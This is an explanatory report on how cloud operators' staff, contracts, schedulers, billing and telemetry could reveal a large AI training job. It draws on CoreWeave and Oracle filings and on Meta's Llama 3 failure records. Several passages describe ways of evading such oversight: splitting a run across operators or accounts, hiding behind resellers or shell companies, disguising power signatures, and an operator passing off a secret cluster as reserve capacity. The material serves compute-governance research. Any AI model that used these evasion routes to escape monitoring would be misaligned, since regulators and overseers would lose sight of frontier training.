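# Which cloud provider staff and internal systems would notice a large AI training job

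## Who runs a cloud cluster and what each of them can see

Cloud computing means renting computers in someone else's data centre. The operator, or cloud provider, is the company or state body that runs the data centre and rents out or assigns the machines. The tenant is the customer or internal team whose work runs on them. An ordinary tenant wants a handful of machines, but one training a large AI model wants thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), all on one fast network, for weeks or months.

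The accelerators work in step. Each does the calculations for a share of the training data or a piece of the model, then exchanges results with the others. The group then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training tunes, and begins the next step. Every chip waits for the slowest one, and a single dead chip or loose cable can stop the whole job, so engineers regularly save the state of the run as a checkpoint. After an interruption, all the machines load the last checkpoint and restart together. A single fault can affect more of the cluster on newer hardware. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that ties 72 accelerators into one unit, one bad part can force the operator to take the whole rack out of service, according to *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU rental companies by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

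*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud providers could do for AI regulators, predicts that a large training job would appear to the operator as tens of thousands of accelerators running at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and sending little to the outside internet. It also warns that these signs would change as training methods changed, and one of them probably has. The *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, an AI-only cloud company, describes clusters on which tenants run training, inference (running a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) side by side. A huge cluster on a fast network is still a good reason to suspect a large training job, but a weaker one than in 2024.

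### Ways of getting the machines

The smallest unit a tenant can rent is a virtual machine, available by the hour or second. The operator's software, called a hypervisor, divides a physical computer into virtual ones. It runs beneath the tenant's operating system, so the operator can take measurements there without logging in to the tenant's systems. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that virtualization hides low-level readings and makes it hard to attribute computing to a particular user. This matters less for a large training job, because the tenant normally rents whole machines rather than sharing them.

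Large tenants reserve clusters in advance, so the operator learns the size of the cluster long before the first job starts. CoreWeave's contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. Its customers mostly sign on take-or-pay terms, meaning they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. Under these terms, the invoice shows how much capacity the tenant had available but reveals little about what it ran.

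With bare metal, the tenant gets whole physical machines and no hypervisor. Heim and colleagues note that the tenant is then responsible for all the software, while the operator keeps control of the network, and that it becomes difficult to measure how busy each chip is. The operator still has out-of-band telemetry, meaning measurements taken through separate management chips, switches, and power and cooling equipment. How much the operator can see probably depends more on who runs the management software than on whether there is a hypervisor. CoreWeave, for example, rents out bare metal but also supplies the software that manages the cluster, and uses it alongside its customers to monitor performance.

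The operator of a managed training service can see more, because it also supplies, and often runs, the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to physical machines. Slurm, a common scheduler for training, can keep a database of who ran which jobs, and CoreWeave's version tracks every workload on the cluster, as Nanos and colleagues explain. CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, a service in which researchers log the progress of their experiments. A tenant that uses all of these tools leaves detailed records on the operator's systems, even if the contract limits which ones staff may open.

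At the other end, a tenant can lease a whole site. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling can see electricity use, deliveries and what its cameras record. A landlord that also installs and repairs the accelerators knows nearly as much as an ordinary cloud provider. One site can have both kinds of landlord. CoreWeave, for example, is a tenant in several of its data centres, so the owner of the building may never deal with the AI company using the machines. A reseller can also stand between a machine's owner and its user. When Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the internet addresses of machines they had rented from smaller providers, several belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. In such cases, the machine's owner may have only the reseller's name on file.

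Finally, the operator may train a model for itself. There may be no invoice, but someone still has to assign the machines and keep them running. Staff may have much freer access to the code and data because these belong to their employer.

### The people

Sales staff and account managers deal with the tenant first, and the tenant usually tells them what the machines are for. CoreWeave tailors its offer to the customer's use, and model training is one of its categories. Credit and legal staff draw up the contract and check that the customer can pay. A deal this large gives them reason to ask who backs the company signing it. Capacity planners decide which customers get which machines and what to build next, so they may know about a large cluster before the data center is finished.

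Once the machines are on, site reliability engineers keep the service running and respond to faults. CoreWeave divides this work between a FleetOps team, which finds and fixes faulty machines, and a CloudOps team, which looks after the overall cloud service. Network engineers run the switches and cables, so they can tell which machines exchange data and how much. Data-centre technicians replace failed parts, and their work orders need to list only a rack and a slot. CoreWeave's job advertisement for an *Operations Engineer, Fleet Reliability* asks the engineer to coordinate repairs with the data-centre, network, hardware and platform teams, so at least five groups, including the engineer's own, might hear about one persistent fault.

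Facility staff manage power and cooling and can see a building's load rise, hold steady or drop suddenly. Billing and finance staff match machines and hours to an account and collect payment. Security teams guard against break-ins, and abuse teams look for tenants who break the rules. Some security staff also monitor their own colleagues. CoreWeave (2026) lists insider-threat monitoring among its functions in the cybersecurity section of its annual filing.

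This work doesn't require a large staff. CoreWeave ended 2025 with 2,189 employees and 43 data centres, and it warns investors that a few customers bring in a substantial part of its revenue. In a company that small and that dependent on a few customers, management almost certainly knows about a tenant with tens of thousands of accelerators, even if a given technician does not.

### Five layers of information

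These people mostly handle usage records, which the operator keeps for its own purposes. The records cover the customer's identity, machines assigned, hours, power, traffic volumes and faults. Operators normally promise not to inspect the customer's code, data or model. Heim and colleagues list the usual exceptions as the customer's permission, legal compulsion and the need to keep the cluster healthy. The last exception gives engineers a legitimate reason to ask for a closer look at a job that keeps crashing.

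The same paper sorts the information into five layers and assesses whether operators already collect each one and how a customer might falsify it.

| Layer | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Can the tenant falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it, potentially |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
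| Cluster level | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to monitor the health of the service | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node level (one machine) | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | Some do; existing tools allow it | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload level | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not rated; operators typically cannot inspect it |

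The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from six interviews with commercial operators, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and from privacy policies and other public documents. Six interviews are enough to show that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

Later evidence supports an answer closer to "yes" in the node-level row. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis sent GPU rental companies a list of what it would test, including readings of how active each accelerator's cores are, an estimate of its arithmetic rate, temperatures, power draw and traffic between chips. Two years earlier some of this might have counted as unusually close monitoring. The list doesn't show how many companies collect these readings, however. Nanos and colleagues found that clouds renting AMD's accelerators tended to lack detailed monitoring, and some companies hurried to create services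 for the test. Many of the dashboards are also there for the tenant, and an operator that installs one doesn't necessarily keep a history for each customer.

The billing row is correct for work done under a single account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that operators bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of calculations. A tenant can't easily alter that figure. If it spreads the work over several accounts or operators, though, each record is accurate but covers only part of the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that identity checks have a similar weakness, because a customer turned away by one provider can split its computing among others. Egan and Heim also wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before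 renting them advanced AI computing.

Numerical precision, the number of digits a chip carries in each calculation, needs more careful interpretation than the table suggests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says precision is unlikely to separate training from inference reliably, because developers have trained large models at low precision too. Heim and colleagues had claimed only that precision helps distinguish AI from most scientific computing, so this limits their claim without refuting it.

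The other is power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) identified training by the rhythm of its steps in a building's electricity use, but they used simulated data and compared training with inference, not with climate models, so the two findings are compatible. Their results also lend some support to the table's last column, because the one disguise that worked for short periods made small training runs need considerably more computing to reach the same result.

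No comparable development has changed the bottom row. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still relies on confidential computing, which requires the customer's cooperation. Secure hardware lets the customer prove a chosen fact about a job without handing over the code or data.

### Four questions, and an operator that may not want to answer

An operator could "know" about a large training job in four different senses: knowing that a very large workload exists, who is paying for it, whether it is training, or what is being trained.

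The existence of a large workload is the easiest thing for a cloud operator to establish. The operator can estimate the maximum computing available to a tenant by multiplying the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the time assigned and an assumed rate of utilization. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, takes tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days. Few customers of any one operator can use nearly that much computing. The estimated maximum doesn't show how the tenant used the computing, which could have gone into one enormous training run, a dozen smaller ones or a chatbot with many users.

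The provider learns who is paying from the contract and the credit check, but a reseller or shell company can hide the real customer even when every machine-hour is recorded correctly. Determining whether the job is training calls for workload classification, which means deciding from usage records or measurements what sort of work is running. The operator may not need a classifier, because a tenant that wants good support has good reason to say that it is training a model. Classification matters when the tenant keeps quiet or lies. Identifying what is being trained requires looking at customer content, and an engineer could spend three months fixing a job's faults without learning whether it will produce a chatbot or a weapons-design tool.

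So far the operator has been a party that the tenant might fool, but a complicit operator knows of the job and wants it kept secret. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes two adversaries, a tenant who disguises training from the cloud provider and an operator who hides it from an outside regulator. The table's last column hardly matters for a complicit operator's tenant, who does not need to falsify records that the operator itself will withhold or rewrite.

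Different evidence is useful against such an operator. The method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* would need chips whose readings the operator cannot switch off or fake. Kimpson and colleagues propose a power meter that does not require trust in the operator. Heim and colleagues see the danger most clearly when an AI developer runs its own data centres, because the developer and operator are then essentially one company with a reason to collude. They suggest inspections and whistleblower schemes.

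Whistleblower schemes make sense only because a cloud operator is made up of many people. Its board can decide to keep a training job secret, but it still needs planners to find the machines and engineers to keep them running. Some of these staff may know a lot about the job without knowing it is secret.

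## Sales, capacity planning, scheduling and billing: OpenAI's leases from CoreWeave and Oracle

A cloud company usually first encounters a large training job as a sales contract, months or years before the job runs. OpenAI rents much of its computing, including from CoreWeave and Oracle, which are publicly traded and have told investors a good deal about the leases. Their statements cover sales and capacity planning well but include much less about scheduling and billing, so the account of those two stages below relies on how such systems generally work.

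### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's first agreement with CoreWeave was worth $11.9 billion. CoreWeave (2025) announced a $4 billion expansion in its results for the second quarter of 2025. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2025) added a deal of up to $6.5 billion, which brought the total to about $22.4 billion. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, OpenAI signed a master services agreement in May 2025, which sets the general terms, and in September signed an order form under it for the $6.5 billion, payable through May 2031. In November 2026, CoreWeave (2026) listed OpenAI among the customers that had expanded again.

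Oracle's lease is more than ten times as large as CoreWeave's. TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains* put it at $300 billion in February 2026, when Oracle announced a plan to raise $50 billion through stock sales and debt to finance it. By November Oracle had raised a final $20 billion and called the contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Oracle's campus at Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete, and the next, in Shackelford County, had all its permits. Oracle and OpenAI plan another 4.5 gigawatts of data centres beyond Abilene.

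In the same statement, Oracle said that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at Abilene. An operator has therefore publicly identified the tenant, purpose and resulting model of a very large job on its site. But OpenAI had begun releasing Astra in September, so there was little left to keep secret by November. The statement also doesn't show when or how Oracle's staff learned this. OpenAI most likely told them, as tenants usually do.

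### Who had to know before the machines were on

CoreWeave's annual report lists its customer-facing departments: sales, marketing, field engineering, support, customer experience, partnerships and revenue operations. Many other groups have to act before a cluster of this size exists. The table below is inferred from the work each group has to do.

| Department | What it needs to know in advance | Does it need the tenant's name? |
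|---|---|---|
| Sales and field engineering | Type and number of accelerators, dates, intended use | Yes |
| Legal, credit and treasury | Price, length of contract, ability to pay | Yes |
| Capacity planning | Size of the block, site, start and end dates | Usually, though a code name would do |
| Purchasing | Orders for chips, switches and power equipment | No |
| Site development and power | Megawatts, cooling, permits, completion date | No, but hard to hide on a dedicated campus |
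| Network engineering | How many machines must share one network | No |
| Support and reliability engineering | Handover date, contacts, how the tenant will use the machines | Usually |
| Financial reporting | Value of the contract and when revenue will arrive | Yes |

A code name on the purchase orders would hide the tenant's identity from perhaps half of these people, but it would do much less to hide the project's size. Purchasing staff know how many chips they ordered, and the people arranging power know how many megawatts the building needs.

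Financing also involves outside lenders. CoreWeave pays for most of its construction with loans backed by take-or-pay contracts, so a lender has to judge whether the customer will pay for the full term. In November 2026 the company carried about $46.9 billion of debt, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. A bank can learn from all this who the customer is and how much computing it has bought, but doesn't need to know which model the customer will train.

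An operator that wanted to keep a tenant secret would therefore have trouble borrowing the way CoreWeave does. It could instead pay with its own cash, state money or a loan from a discreet lender. A government that builds the cluster itself avoids this problem, although its purchasing and power staff still have to do the same work.

### The 10% disclosure rule

Under ASC 280, the US accounting standard on segment reporting, a listed company must disclose when one outside customer brings in 10% or more of a year's revenue, and state the amount. This helps investors see whether the company depends on one or two customers. The company doesn't have to name the customer. A foreign government counts as one customer, as do companies under common control if the seller knows they are connected.

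In its filing to sell shares, CoreWeave attributed 62% of its 2024 revenue to Microsoft and another 15% to a company it didn't name (Fortune, 2025). In a later filing, it attributed 67% of its 2025 revenue to Microsoft and said that no other customer had reached 10%.

OpenAI was therefore below the threshold for being named in the same year that its commitments reached $22.4 billion. The rule counts revenue already earned, and CoreWeave earns most of its revenue as it delivers capacity. CoreWeave still named OpenAI when it warned investors that it depended on a few customers, because it expected OpenAI to become a significant one. Most public information about these leases comes from such warnings and from press releases, where cloud companies like to advertise large customers.

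Well before the 10% rule applies, readers of the accounts can learn from the backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) that a very large customer is coming. CoreWeave's backlog was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, and the company told shareholders that no customer accounted for more than 35% of it, down from 85% a year earlier. OpenAI's commitments would make up about a third of that backlog if CoreWeave had delivered little of the capacity by then.

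A named customer may not be the one using the machines. Microsoft is also a cloud provider and can let others use the machines it rents, so the 67% figure can't be used to tell whose jobs ran on them. The rule also doesn't cover private operators, state bodies without listed shares, or any training the operator does for itself.

### Why capacity planners notice a new block

Cloud companies ration accelerators with quotas and reservations. A quota limits how many machines of a given type an account may start. New accounts usually get low quotas and have to ask for more, though fraudsters can get around this by opening many accounts and starting a few machines on each. A quota doesn't guarantee that machines will be free. For that, the customer needs a reservation, which sets aside particular capacity, often for payment in advance. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells reservations for AI work called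 Capacity Blocks, and TechTarget reports that it raised their price by about 15% in January 2026.

Spare machines have been hard to find. The A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, was two generations behind the current ones at the start of 2026, but AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in February that the company had never retired an A100 server and was "completely sold out" of them. AI training explains only part of the demand. Garman said some customers can't switch to newer chips because their scientific and older applications need more precise arithmetic than those chips offer.

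Later statements from CoreWeave support this. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in August 2026 that near-term capacity remained "effectively sold out", Fortune (2026) reported. In November he said that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity that day to waiting buyers but had chosen to hold some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

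Prices are better evidence of demand than executives' statements, because executives have an interest in telling investors that demand is high. International Business Times reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. The two increases compound to 37.5%, which is consistent with the 30% to 50% rise that Gulf News gives for rentals of Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, the generations that include the A100 and H100.

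A customer that wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 38,000 H100s, or nearly 4,800 eight-chip servers, on the assumptions set out further down. If each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster needs about 53 megawatts. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had just over 850 megawatts running in 43 data centres, an average of 20 megawatts per site. The job would fill more than two average sites and use about 6% of the company's power.

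A cloud company might well have 6% of its machines idle on a given day, between customers or awaiting repair, but they would be scattered across many buildings among other tenants' machines. Chips training a model together need faster links than that allows. To assemble a block of machines on a single network, a planner has to move other tenants, wait for their contracts to expire or give the customer a new building. The customer could instead train across several sites, but the operator would then have to reserve machines at each site and provide fast links between them. All of these options involve people outside the planning team, and some involve other customers.

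Cloud providers usually construct new buildings for their largest tenants. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for 3.1 gigawatts of power, more than three times what it had running. By September 2026 it had 4.6 gigawatts under contract and 1.7 running, so its planners must be assigning capacity that nobody has built yet.

A tenant that already holds a large reservation needs no new machines to begin another training run. OpenAI doesn't have to call a capacity planner when it stops one job and starts the next, and CoreWeave tells investors that customers can move the same capacity between training and inference as their needs change. Planners know how large a job OpenAI could run but may not know when one begins.

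The other exception is capacity that the operator keeps for itself. Operators ordinarily hold reserves to replace broken machines or to keep room for a better-paying customer. CoreWeave did not say how much it was holding back, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a job there. But a complicit operator could describe a secret cluster as a reserve and satisfy most of the sales staff. Staff who can see the machines drawing full power would be harder to deceive, and the reserve would become harder to explain if salespeople were turning away customers for months.

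### What a scheduler records

Once the machines exist, a scheduler has to assign work to them. How much this reveals depends mainly on whose scheduler it is.

Take an operator that trains its own models. A research team asks for 4,800 servers for 90 days. Its request contains the name of the team, the number and type of machines, a priority, a time limit and two special conditions: all the machines must start together, and they must be close to one another on the network. In outline, the scheduler handles the request like this:

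1. It checks that the team exists and has enough quota at that priority.
2. It searches for healthy machines of the right type.
3. It holds the job in a queue until all 4,800 are available, because the job can't start with only some of them. Engineers call this gang scheduling.
4. It picks a group of machines with fast links between them.
5. If there are too few, it may stop jobs with lower priority to make room.
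6. It starts the programs together and logs which machines they occupy. If one fails, it finds a replacement so that the job can restart. When the job finishes or its time runs out, it releases the machines.

This request alone would give a reader strong reason to suspect training, because few other jobs need thousands of accelerators to start at once, on one network, for three months. A chatbot service of the same total size would normally consist of many copies of a model, each on a small group of machines, and the copies can start one at a time and run in different buildings. Some large scientific simulations would have nearly the same requirements, so the request isn't proof.

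Step 5 also draws the attention of other users. When a high-priority job pushes their jobs off a crowded cluster, they find their work back in the queue and want to know why. A team at a complicit operator could give its job a dull name and hide the entry from most colleagues, but it would find it harder to explain why 4,800 servers were unavailable.

Google's Borg is the best-known internal scheduler. Its users submit jobs with an owner, a priority and a number of identical tasks, and Borg stops low-priority tasks when a more important job needs the capacity. Meta's MAST schedules AI training across several regions. An engineer submits a training job without choosing a data centre, and MAST places both the job and its data. The staff who run MAST therefore already have something close to a company-wide list of training jobs.

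Several operators have published such records, called cluster traces, for researchers to study. Tirmazi and colleagues (2020) at Google released a month of records from eight Borg clusters. Jeon and colleagues (2019) studied about 96,000 jobs that ran on a Microsoft GPU cluster over 75 days in 2017. They combined the scheduler's logs with the jobs' own logs to examine how long jobs waited for machines close together and why training runs failed. Weng and colleagues (2022) analysed two months of work on an Alibaba cluster with more than 6,000 GPUs. Heim and colleagues cite all three as examples of operators already collecting and analysing technical information for business purposes.

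These traces are good evidence of what an internal operator can record, but weaker evidence of what a large training job looks like today, because the jobs in them were much smaller. The whole Alibaba cluster had about a sixth as many accelerators as the 38,000-chip job above. The operators also removed or scrambled identifying details before publication, so their own staff had more information than outside researchers do.

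A cloud tenant often runs its own scheduler. For example, it might rent 4,800 servers and install Slurm or Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many machines) on them. Job names, owners and priorities then stay in the tenant's own database. The operator's records list which machines the account has and for what dates. Those records are the same whether the tenant runs one job on all the servers, runs three hundred small ones or leaves half the cluster idle.

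The operator can recover some of the missing information. It built the network, so it knows which machines could take part in the same job. Heim and colleagues point out that traffic between two machines suggests they are working on the same task, even when nobody can tell what the task is. An engineer can also ask the tenant. A managed version of Slurm like CoreWeave's reduces the difference between the two arrangements.

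### From machine-hours to the size of a job

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has used. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed and the hours used by an assumed utilization, the share of peak speed that the job achieves.

One can run the sum backwards to find how many chips a job needs. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. With a utilization of 34%, it does useful work at about 336 trillion operations a second. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the number of chips for 10^26 operations is

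10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 38,000

Each chip runs for 2,160 hours, which makes about 83 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the customer would pay about $165 million. If $2 was a fair price before the increases of late 2026, a new customer might have paid between $215 million and $250 million by the autumn.

For the same total, the same 90 days and the same utilization, Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000 H100s. Their footnote doesn't give a speed per chip, but the figures imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second, well below the 989 trillion used to estimate 38,000 chips. Nvidia also sold a slower H100 on a plug-in card, rated at about 756 trillion, which would raise the estimate from 38,000 to 50,000. Spare machines and time lost to faults could account for the remainder, or Heim and colleagues may have rounded up generously.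 At $2 an hour per chip, their estimate comes to about $260 million, over 50% more than the cost of using 38,000 chips.

An operator estimating a customer's computation from its bills faces the same uncertainty in the other direction. If a customer has paid for 83 million GPU-hours on H100s, that comes to 10^26 operations at 34% utilization and 2.9 × 10^26 at 100%. The chip's peak speed doubles at 8-bit precision, which would raise the maximum to 5.9 × 10^26. Nobody reaches 100% on a real training run, but a tenant with good engineers can certainly beat 34%. An operator that wants a true maximum has to use the higher figures, and will then suspect many more customers.

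All these figures describe the customer's whole account, including any machines that stood idle under a take-or-pay contract. A bill therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the largest single job, which can be much smaller.

For an established AI company, this bound is too high to be of much use. At $165 million per run, OpenAI's $22.4 billion of commitments to CoreWeave would pay for about 135 runs of 10^26 operations, and CoreWeave's staff already know that OpenAI can train a large model. The method is more useful for an unfamiliar customer. If a property company or a newly registered research institute has reserved 38,000 accelerators, the billing total alone is a good reason to ask questions.

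Operators can narrow the bound by reading counters on the chips that record how many instructions have run, measuring how fast data moves to and from memory, or estimating activity from power use. Heim and colleagues call this the empirical approach, as opposed to the theoretical one based on billing. It accounts for idle machines but doesn't reveal how the tenant divided the work among jobs. Power is also an imperfect guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of computing.

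A customer can also split one job between operators. Suppose it trains a model on 38,000 H100s at one company for 45 days, then moves the saved model to the same number of H100s at another company for 45 more. Each operator records 5 × 10^25 operations, half the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to track the rate of computing as well as the total. Both companies would then see a customer computing fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in three months, even though it stayed with each for only half that time.

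Running half of the job at each company at the same time would also halve the rate. But the two clusters would have to exchange results over a long distance, and operators meter the data that enters and leaves their networks, so a steady flow between the clusters would be a useful clue.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest that operators share information about customers approaching a threshold, to catch those who split their work across operators. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would still have to recognize the same customer behind two different accounts.

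The comparison would also produce many innocent matches. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave and Oracle, and in 2026 it signed with the Australian company Firmus for capacity at two data centres in Malaysia, according to 24 Канал's *Акції Oracle злетіли на 5,5% завдяки мільярдним контрактам на штучний інтелект*. OpenAI has ordinary reasons to rent from several suppliers when all of them are short of machines.

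As a cloud provider grows, a job of the same size can fall below the 10% disclosure threshold. A customer that paid CoreWeave an illustrative $165 million for one run would have accounted for more than 70% of its $229 million revenue in 2023, just under 9% in 2024 and about 3% in 2025. CoreWeave expects revenue of at least $13 billion for 2026, so a customer could buy seven such runs that year without reaching 10%.

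An operator that trains a model for itself has no customer to bill, so the run appears in its accounts only as ordinary costs such as electricity and wear on the machines. Its finance staff may still notice the missing revenue. When buyers are waiting, an operator that keeps 38,000 accelerators for itself for three months gives up about $165 million in revenue, and somebody has to explain this when the sales department asks why it can't rent them to customers.

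## Meta's record of interruptions during Llama 3 training

Meta, an operator that trains models for itself, published a count in 2024 of everything that had stopped the training of Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. The run used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, eight to a server, and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. The count shows how often a large training job breaks down and gives some idea of how often a person has to step in.

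### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over a 54-day period. It planned 47 of them, either for automated maintenance, such as upgrading firmware (the software built into a device), or so that staff could change the configuration or the training data. The other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
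| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance on a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| Memory on the GPU chip itself | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Eleven other causes | 42 | 10.0% |

The counts add up to 419, but one of Meta's percentages is wrong. Meta attributed 30.1% of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. As printed, the percentages add up to only about 95%. The same mistake affects Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions. Based on the counts, they caused 268, or 64%.

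Meta linked about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The rows don't quite add up to this figure. Faults in GPUs and other server parts, plus unplanned maintenance, come to 77%, and including switches and cables would raise that to 85%.

Despite the interruptions, the job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Even if interruptions caused all of the lost time, they took up at most 2.4 hours a day, or an average of about 17 minutes each, including the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

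Later papers sometimes quote the record loosely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including those from planned maintenance and software bugs. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours, and those that Meta linked to hardware came about every four hours.

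### From 16,384 chips to 100,000

The rate per chip follows from two divisions:

419 ÷ 54 ≈ 7.76 interruptions a day

7.76 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.00047 interruptions per GPU per day

If each chip, together with its share of the server and network, causes interruptions at this rate and independently of the others, the expected number of interruptions is the rate multiplied by the number of chips and the number of days. A job on 1,000 GPUs would stop about once every two days and have a 62% chance of getting through any given day without an interruption. The 38,000-chip job from the previous section would stop 18 times a day, or about 1,600 times in 90 days. A job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour.

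It is reasonable to assume that most faults on most days are independent of each other. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, makes this assumption when deciding how many spare machines to keep ready. Wan and colleagues found that faults usually hit one machine at a time and that simultaneous failures of several machines were extremely rare. They calculated that a job on 1,024 machines needs only four spares to cover 99% of cases. They treated a failed network switch separately, because it can take out 32 machines at once.

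Shared equipment violates the assumption in a way that reduces the number of interruptions. When a switch or a power feed fails, everything connected to it may go down, but the job stops only once. Bad batches of parts and faulty firmware give many machines the same weakness, so faults arrive in bursts, and an average from a good month will be too low for a bad one.

Meta's research clusters had several such bursts. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two of the clusters over 11 months. On the larger one, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A GPU driver bug was the main cause of failed jobs in late 2023, and bad network links on a handful of servers raised the rate again in the summer of 2024. Some of the increases appeared only because new health checks detected previously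 uncounted faults.

A few servers also failed repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues call these "lemon nodes" and found 40 across the two clusters. On the larger cluster, they made up 1.2% of the machines but affected 13% of daily jobs. After Meta began finding and removing them, the failure rate among jobs on at least 512 GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

### Fewer faults per server, but a bigger job

Meta updated its figures in February 2026. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Llama 3 ran on 2,048 servers, so its 7.76 unexpected interruptions a day come to 3.8 per 1,000 servers. The newer job's rate is about 40% lower.

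But the job was twice as large. If it also had eight GPUs per server, it stopped about nine times a day, slightly more often than Llama 3's training did. Each stop took less time away from training, between five and eight minutes on average if the nine together used up 3% to 5% of the day.

The causes of interruptions also changed. Per server, faulty GPU computation caused almost 90% fewer interruptions than in 2024, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to earlier work on particular kinds of failure and quicker isolation of misbehaving chips. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory became the leading cause, with 155 of 678 interruptions, although it too caused slightly fewer interruptions per server. Failures in devices attached to the server's internal connections rose from a negligible number to 122. Some solid-state drives had a firmware bug that put them into read-only mode, a kind of fault that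 many machines can share.

Another 37 interruptions came from numerical faults, in which a calculation gave a meaningless result or a chip returned a wrong answer without reporting an error. Meta traced all 37 to seven servers. Finding the cause took people from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Engineers looked up which server held those parameters and tested it. They could do this because the model belonged to Meta, whereas a cloud provider would need its customer's help.

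At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. But their other figure, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, implies a failure about every 50 minutes at that scale, and even Llama 3's higher rate implies one every half hour. The larger cluster spans several buildings, which adds network equipment that can fail, and newly installed machines may have more faults than machines that have run for a year. Either could explain part of the gap, but the difference between 18 and 50 minutes is almost threefold, so the 18-minute figure needs some caution.

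If the figure is right, restarting the whole job after each failure, which takes about 10 minutes at this size, would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Meta's solution is to divide the job into groups, each training its own copy of the model and regularly exchanging results with the others. When a machine breaks, only its group has to restart. Salpekar and colleagues tried this on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 groups. When they deliberately stopped one group, the whole job stalled for about three minutes instead of ten, which would raise useful time to an estimated 80%. The moments when every chip in the cluster stops, which an observer might look for, would then be much shorter.

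### ByteDance and the research clusters

ByteDance's records suggest that Meta's experience is fairly typical. Wan and colleagues followed two production jobs, one lasting three months and the other one month, each on 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation. Both reached up to 97% useful time. The paper lists 155 resolved incidents for the longer job and 94 for the shorter, excluding restarts in which engineers deliberately changed the code or data. On 1,200 servers, that is at least 1.4 and 2.6 incidents per 1,000 servers a day. Part of the difference came from the extra custom code the shorter job needed for its less standard type of model.

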